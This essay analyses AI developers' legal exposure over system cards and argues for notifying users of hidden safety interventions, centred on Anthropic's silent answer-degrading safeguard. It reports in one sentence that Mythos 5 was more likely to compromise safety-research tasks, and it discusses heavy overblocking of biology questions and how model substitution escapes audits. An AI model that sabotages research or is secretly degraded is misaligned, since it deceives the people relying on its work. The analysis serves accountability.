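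The preemption theory has drawn strong criticism. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act". Jung (2026) had raised similar doubts in February in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. Jung works for TechFreedom, a technology-policy group that raised another objection in a March letter. Past FTC policy statements summarised decided cases, but TechFreedom (2026) found that none of the agency's consumer cases about AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. A final statement would therefore be guidance about the FTC's views, and courts could disagree with it.

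Congress has clearer power to preempt state law. The executive order also asked White House advisers to recommend legislation for a national framework. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, introduced in September 2025, would suspend many state AI laws for five years. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed it or any comparable measure, and pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

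Any such bill matters to customers mainly because of how it treats general consumer law. In June 2025 senators negotiated a revision to an earlier moratorium that would have exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, unless those laws placed an undue burden on AI. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. A law with that exemption would probably still allow a case like *Kahn*, though companies would argue over what counts as an undue burden. If a law had no such exemption, it could end many state claims over misleading descriptions of AI products and leave customers dependent on the FTC.

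### Documentation as a false statement

A system card can also create liability if it is inaccurate. Texas applied this principle to technical claims in its September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

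Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain what such a figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also give customers documentation of its products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses. Texas therefore used an ordinary consumer statute to protect Pieces' hospital customers by requiring documentation.

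System cards contain many comparable figures. Simula's reviewers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 card, partly because the results depended on internal testing methods. The results may still be accurate, but the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so Anthropic would need to produce its own evidence if anyone challenged the results.

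A card can also mislead through emphasis. Simula reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety-research tasks. The reviewers thought Anthropic had played down this decline, among others. Anthropic could answer that it included the result and that specialists read the whole document.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation was the first public test of the law and came from comparing two of OpenAI's documents. OpenAI's safety framework called for safeguards against harmful behaviour by the model itself once it reached a certain level of hacking ability. OpenAI treated the new model as having reached that level but did not apply those safeguards.

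OpenAI denied violating SB 53. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any action.

The dispute depends on the scope of an exception in SB 53. The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception does not cover the developer's separate duty to comply with its own framework. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI's honest belief in a different reading would not be a complete defence, although it could reduce the penalty.

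### Whether liability discourages candour

A company that faces penalties for inaccurate statements may decide to disclose less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk because saying nothing is safer.

A large developer does not reduce its legal risk by leaving a required item out of its transparency report, because the maximum penalty is the same for omitting the item as for lying about it. The good-faith exception also protects a developer whose honest, reasonable prediction turns out to be wrong. But the worry that disclosure adds legal risk is justified for anything a developer discloses voluntarily, because SB 53 only encourages companies to disclose more than the minimum and consumer law has no general good-faith exception. Anthropic's paragraph about the fourth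 safeguard may have been voluntary.

Keeping a practice hidden is also risky, because employees may reveal it. However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff who work on critical safety incidents, and only reports about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. An employee who objected on consumer-protection grounds to weakened answers would need to rely on other law.

Congress faced a similar problem in 1998, when companies were reluctant to share what they knew about the Year 2000 computer bug in case their statements proved wrong. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act shielded them from most civil liability for inaccurate statements about the bug unless they had known the statements were false, meant to deceive, or been reckless. A similar rule for system cards could protect honest mistakes in risk assessments. It would not need to protect a misleading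 launch announcement, because a company knows which safeguards it has built.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI startups, objects to mandatory reports for a different reason. In *AI Model Facts*, which the firm published, Perault argues that the fear of penalties for errors burdens small companies most. SB 53 partly addresses this objection by penalizing only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

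Perault also warns that some mandates violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts more readily accept requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information than requirements to give an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked California's demand that social networks report how they moderate contested kinds of content. A duty to predict catastrophic risks would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a duty to tell a customer that a weaker model had answered. Perault instead proposes a short fact sheet linked from the product, with entries such as the release date, supported languages and benchmark scores. None of the suggested entries covers safety interventions.

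## What meaningful notice of a safety intervention would require

A developer can comply with the documentation laws in California, New York and the European Union without telling a user that it has changed an answer. This matters partly because research on substituted models suggests that users usually cannot recognise a changed answer themselves.

### Whether users can detect a substituted model

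Most of this research concerns resellers that charge for one model and secretly supply a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the problem as an information asymmetry, because the provider knows which model answered and the customer sees only the text.

Auditors can often detect when a service has completely replaced the advertised model with another. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model from its one-word answers, and 92 of the 96 services tested matched the model they claimed to offer. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) uses token counts, which differ between models because they split text in different ways. In one simulation, the counts matched the advertised model's exactly on five test prompts, then differed by −7 to +23 tokens after the service switched to a cheaper model.

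Occasional substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls it "invisible in any single response" and looks for an excess of unusual answers in a batch of 200. When a service sent one request in ten to a substitute model, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method detected nothing. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights (the numerical values that define it), which Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish for their leading models.

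A switch partway through a conversation is even harder to recognise. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model taking over from another imitates the style of the earlier answers. A text classifier distinguished Claude Haiku 5.5 from the more expensive Sonnet 5.5 in 87% of cases when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but in only 54% when it had taken over from another model. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, since DeepSeek's model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

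OpenAI's assurance in 2025 that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked was probably safer than that, because a provider can give its own model the right name. The Decoder reported that some users identified the substitute, a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". But TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who could neither turn off the model switching nor easily tell when it happened.

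Tian proposes a better test that sends the same conversation to the official version of the model and compares the answers. It detected 81% of substitutions after four answers and wrongly flagged about 6% of sessions in which the model had not been substituted. However, the test needs an official version that the auditor can trust, so customers have nothing to compare the answers with if the developer itself weakens them.

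None of these studies tested a safeguard like the hidden one Anthropic launched with Fable 5, which weakened the same model on selected subjects. Requests for a random number or a favourite word would not have triggered it, so the service would have passed tests that used them. If the safeguard had affected 0.03% of a customer's requests, an audit of 200 requests would have included an average of 0.06 affected answers. Customers therefore depend on the provider to disclose such a safeguard.

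### The parts of a notice

Customers need general notice before they pay and case-by-case notice before they rely on an affected answer. The case-by-case notice should stay attached to the answer, because people reread old conversations and copy answers into documents for colleagues who never saw the original conversation. This notice should be a short label beside the answer in an app, and fields in the same response as the text in an API.

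The provider should state that it intervened and what it did. "Safety measures may have affected this answer" is not enough, because users cannot tell whether they received a refusal, another model's work or a weakened answer. If another model answered, users need its name, because models can differ in behaviour as well as ability. Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5.1 that falling back to other models caused minor declines in several tests of behaviour, because the substitutes were less well aligned.

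The reason for an intervention is hard to state in a notice because too much detail could help someone evade the check. Regulation B, a U.S. credit rule, offers a useful compromise. A lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons and cannot simply cite its internal standards, but it does not have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant. An AI company could similarly name the subject that triggered a check without revealing the words, score or threshold involved. The notice should not accuse the user, because an automated flag does not prove bad intent.

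Once notified, users need a way to respond, such as rephrasing the request, choosing another model or applying for wider access. OpenAI planned notices of this kind for its coding tool, Codex. A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's plan to tell people when it reroutes them and to link to its verification process.

Suppose the student revising for a toxicology exam pays for Model A, and the provider sends the question to the weaker Model B. The label could read:

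> Model B wrote this answer, not Model A. An automated check flagged your question as possible work with toxic substances, which Model A does not help with. The check sometimes flags harmless questions. Model B will also answer your next questions in this chat.
>
> Try Model A again | Report a mistake | What Model A restricts

A developer using the API could receive the same information as data:

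```json
{
  "intervention": {
    "type": "model_fallback",
    "requested_model": "model-a",
    "answering_model": "model-b",
    "reason_code": "bio_toxic_substances",
    "user_message": "A different model answered because a check flagged this question.",
    "applies_for_seconds": 3600,
    "charged_for_blocked_attempt": false,
    "report_url": "https://provider.example/report/48213"
  }
}
```

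The reason code should stay the same so that software can act on it, but the provider can improve the wording of the message. Anthropic already identifies both models and the category of the refusal in its API responses. The sample adds how long the switch lasts, whether the customer paid for the blocked attempt, and a link for reporting a mistake.

The link should work for people who have no account with the provider. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* asks anyone who appeals to supply a user ID and an organisation ID. That is reasonable for an account holder, but a patient using a hospital's chatbot would know neither. Anyone who reports a mistake should get an answer, and a refund if the provider charged for it.

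### Layered notice in data-protection law

European data-protection law relies mainly on layered notice to give people complicated information without overwhelming them. A layered notice puts the essential facts first and makes the details easy to reach. The EU's data-protection authorities explained this approach in their 2018 guidelines on transparency.

According to the guidelines, the first layer should tell people who is using their data, why, and what rights they have. It should also cover whatever will affect them most or could surprise them. Companies can add "just-in-time" notices when they collect particular data, and should make the full information available in one place. The authorities considered it unfair to tell people to keep checking a privacy policy for changes.

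A system card can be a good final layer under this approach, but it cannot replace the layers above it. A safeguard that secretly weakens answers would surprise customers, so its disclosure belongs in the first layer. Revising the card later would not be enough, since customers have no reason to reread it.

The French regulator, the CNIL, applied the transparency rules to Google in January 2019 and fined the company €50 million. People setting up an Android phone could find out how Google used their data, but the information was spread across several documents, and users sometimes needed five or six actions to get a full account of personalised advertising or location tracking. The CNIL also found some of the descriptions too vague. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020.

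The CNIL objected to Google scattering essential facts among layers, not to the layers themselves. Anthropic similarly divided its account of the Fable 5 safeguards between the announcement and the card. The comparison has limits, because the fine also covered Google's failure to obtain valid consent for personalised advertising, and the EU's data-protection regulation concerns personal data rather than the quality of a service. The decision shows how to give notice but does not itself require a company to disclose that it has weakened an answer.

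### From the provider to the deployer to the user

A notice may have to pass through several companies, because a model provider can sell through a cloud company to a deployer, whose customers are the end users. The cloud company can pass the notice on. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, for example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, passes on the category and a sentence of explanation.

The notice is more likely to get lost in the deployer's software. In its June 2026 documentation, Anthropic warned developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that looks only for errors will miss it. In batch jobs, which process many requests together, a refused item is also marked "succeeded", sometimes without an explanation. In products where one AI agent delegates work to others, the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made inside tools, so a refusal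 in one of those calls may leave a gap in the final answer that nobody explains to the user.

Even a careful developer could miss some switches. After a classifier declines a request and the conversation switches to a fallback model, Anthropic sends later requests straight to that model for about an hour. The later responses name the model that answered, but they lack the marker that came with the first switch because no classifier declined those requests. An app that displays a notice only when the marker appears will label only the first fallback answer.

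Some deployers may see the information and choose not to show it to users. Automatic fallback gives them usable text, and they may not want customers to know which company supplies their model. They could keep the supplier confidential by telling users only that a less capable model had answered.

Providers could make it normal for deployers to notify users of safety interventions by supplying ready-to-display text, marking every affected response and requiring deployers to pass the notice on. Anthropic already requires its business customers to warn users that outputs may be wrong. Deployers also need to know whom to notify. OpenAI's documentation on cybersecurity checks refers to identifiers for a developer's individual users, which could help a provider restrict one person rather than all of the product's users.

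### The case for silence

Anthropic's stated reason for hiding the fourth safeguard applies to any system that detects misuse. If flags are visible, people with bad intentions can tell whether the system has detected them. A visible system therefore needs a wider safety margin to remain effective while people probe it, so it flags more harmless requests. Anthropic accepted such a margin for cybersecurity on Fable 5.1 and acknowledged that it would block some harmless work. Secrecy can therefore benefit ordinary users as well as the public.

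Waiting until a visible system is good enough also deprives everyone of the model in the meantime. If the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even a slightly better chance of stopping it may justify many disappointing answers.

Notices can also do harm. A nurse who reads that a safety check has linked her question to biological weapons may feel accused and stop asking legitimate questions. Users who see too many notices will start to ignore them.

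### Replies to it

A provider can disclose that a classifier has acted without revealing how it works. Even this notice gives some information to people probing the classifier, but Anthropic accepts that risk for biology and cybersecurity, where it considers the dangers severe. It therefore needs a particular reason to hide a safeguard against faster AI development.

Critics also doubt that silence would fool the most capable adversaries. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argued that a well-resourced state would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, while ordinary people could not. Another replied that a developer who had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare the answers with. The detection research gives the second commenter some support, but it also means that innocent users would have little chance of finding out that their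 answers had been weakened.

The more serious objection is that a deliberately weakened answer can end up in a product, whereas a refusal leaves the user without an answer. If a classifier wrongly flags a hospital's software supplier, the resulting faults could affect people who have never used the model. A provider that is unsure whether a customer is dangerous therefore has a good reason not to give that customer defective work, and it can suspend the account if it is sure.

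Users who aren't told about an intervention also can't make the complaints that would reveal mistakes, which removes much of the pressure to improve. The need to resist probing can justify giving users a vague reason, and perhaps a delayed one, but it only weakly justifies presenting deliberately poor work as the model's best.

### Laws that require secrecy

Some laws forbid a company to tell customers what it suspects. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and may not tell the people involved about the report. In the United Kingdom, bank staff who tip off a customer in a way likely to prejudice an investigation can go to prison for up to two years.

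These rules can harm innocent customers. In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank* (2012), a customer claimed to have lost more than $300 million because the bank delayed transfers it suspected of involving money laundering and then refused to explain why. The High Court in London ruled for the bank because the contract implicitly allowed the bank to withhold both the payments and the explanation.

The case supports keeping reasons secret, but Shah knew that the money had not moved. Silent degradation would be closer to a bank sending part of the money and confirming the full amount. The British rules also set a timetable for a public authority, which normally has seven working days to object to a transaction. An objection blocks the transaction for a further 31 days unless a court extends the period.

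No comparable law appears to require an AI developer to hide a safeguard from its customers. Judging by the banking rules, a legislature that allowed this might require a defined danger, a report to someone outside the company, and an end date.

### A million requests

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice between a hidden and a visible safeguard depends on error rates. Of a million requests, 200 come from people the safeguard is meant to stop, and both systems catch all of them. The hidden system wrongly flags 0.01% of the remaining requests, and the visible one wrongly flags 0.1%. The costs per mistake come from the earlier example of a firm that trained models for hospitals.

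| | Hidden system | Visible system |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets caught | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are mistakes | 33% | 83% |
| Wrongly flagged requests whose senders are told | None | All |
| Cost per mistake | $1,500 | $460 |
| Total cost of mistakes | $150,000 | $460,000 |

The hidden system flags about 300 requests in all, or 0.03%, the share Anthropic estimated for Fable 5. Compared with the visible system, it leaves customers as a group $310,000 better off on these figures, but 100 of them lose three times as much and cannot do anything about it.

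The result changes if a hidden mistake costs more than $4,600, which is quite possible when faulty code goes into use. The table also leaves out customers whose requests passed but who couldn't be sure they had. If 10,000 of the million requests came from people working near the boundary, and they spent about 20 minutes checking each answer when it was in fact normal, the value of their time would cancel the hidden system's advantage.

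Error rates can also fall. At $460 per mistake, the visible system becomes cheaper once it wrongly flags fewer than about 326 requests, an error rate of roughly 0.033%. The provider has a strong incentive to reduce these errors because it receives the complaints and loses the customers. Under the hidden system, customers bear most of the cost of errors, and the provider may receive no complaints.

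A defender of silence should object to the assumption that both systems catch all 200 targets. If visibility allowed even one person to get through and cause a catastrophe, that loss could exceed everything in the table. This could be decisive for a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons. For a safeguard meant to slow competitors' development of language models, the harm from a single missed request is much less direct, so the losses to innocent customers deserve more weight.

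### Options between silence and immediate notice

A provider could delay notice, for example by telling a customer after a week which answers it had weakened. American law already lets police delay notice of some property searches, usually for up to 30 days after they carry out a warrant. A delay would slow attempts to probe the safeguard, and the customer could still recheck the work and ask for a refund. But notice would come too late for anyone who had already used the affected code, and it would have to arrive before the provider deleted its records. For Fable 5, Anthropic planned to delete most of these records after 30 days.

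Account-level notice is less precise because the provider tells a customer that it has flagged some recent requests without identifying them. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that API customers receive warnings based on violations across their whole account. Such a warning works well for a customer who is knowingly breaking the rules, but a company with 5,000 engineers would learn only that some of its recent work might be unreliable.

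Published counts would help outsiders more than individual customers. Anthropic already publishes figures twice a year on subjects such as government requests for data, and could add the number of user requests each safeguard affected. It would also need to estimate how many of those user requests were harmless. At launch, Anthropic stated that the visible safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure does not separate mistakes from correct flags. Regular counts would at least show whether a safeguard was affecting more of the traffic over time.

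An outside auditor could examine a sample of flagged requests, check how many were harmless and measure how much worse the answers became. Of the four options, only this one would test the provider's claims. The auditor would see customers' private requests and so would need to follow strict confidentiality rules. The provider should not be able to suppress the results.

None of these fully replaces immediate notice. If a government permitted a hidden safeguard for a grave danger, the best arrangement would probably combine an outside audit, published counts, and delayed notice to everyone the system had wrongly flagged. Account-level notice would add little.

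### How Anthropic's fix compares

In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the worst feature of the fourth safeguard. Users can now see when the safeguard affects a request and report a mistaken block.

The general notice is weaker. The list in the launch announcement is incomplete, and customers cannot easily look up in advance which model will take over. Anthropic does not publish each model's default routing through its API, and the routing changes. In June the company promised a fallback to Opus 4.8 for requests about frontier-model development, but by September it was testing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 as the fallback.

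The stated reason for the safeguard has also changed. Anthropic introduced it mainly out of concern about speeding up dangerous AI development, but now describes the "frontier_llm" category as covering help with competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. A safety researcher who triggers the safeguard by mistake could reasonably think Anthropic was alleging a breach of contract. A better message would give the safety reason and make clear that being flagged does not mean the user has been found in breach.

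Customers have limited remedies for mistakes. Anthropic offers reviews of bans, warnings and holds on organisations, but its appeals page does not mention individual flagged requests. A customer can report one through the product, but the company does not appear to promise a decision or a refund, even in the categories where it charges for refusals. It also did not offer to identify the answers it had weakened in June.

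The biology safeguard is the best available evidence of how a visible system can improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch to release the model sooner. Constantin's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. On August 7, Anthropic announced a new classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

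A reduction of that size would take the invented visible system from 1,000 mistakes to 150 and make it less harmful than the hidden one. But Anthropic measured fallbacks, not mistakes, and did not publish how many remained. It credits experts' comments and new training data for the improvement, so the announcement is not proof that users' complaints caused it. Requests Anthropic considers open to misuse, including some in virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to Opus 5. The toxicology student might now get an answer from Fable 5, but a professional toxicologist probably would not.

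The biology launch also weakens Anthropic's argument that it hid the fourth safeguard because a robust visible one would have taken time to build. Anthropic had the same problem in biology on the same day and chose a broad, visible filter that it could narrow later. It could have done the same for frontier-model development. More machine-learning engineers would have had harmless requests blocked in the first weeks, but they would have known and could have used another model.
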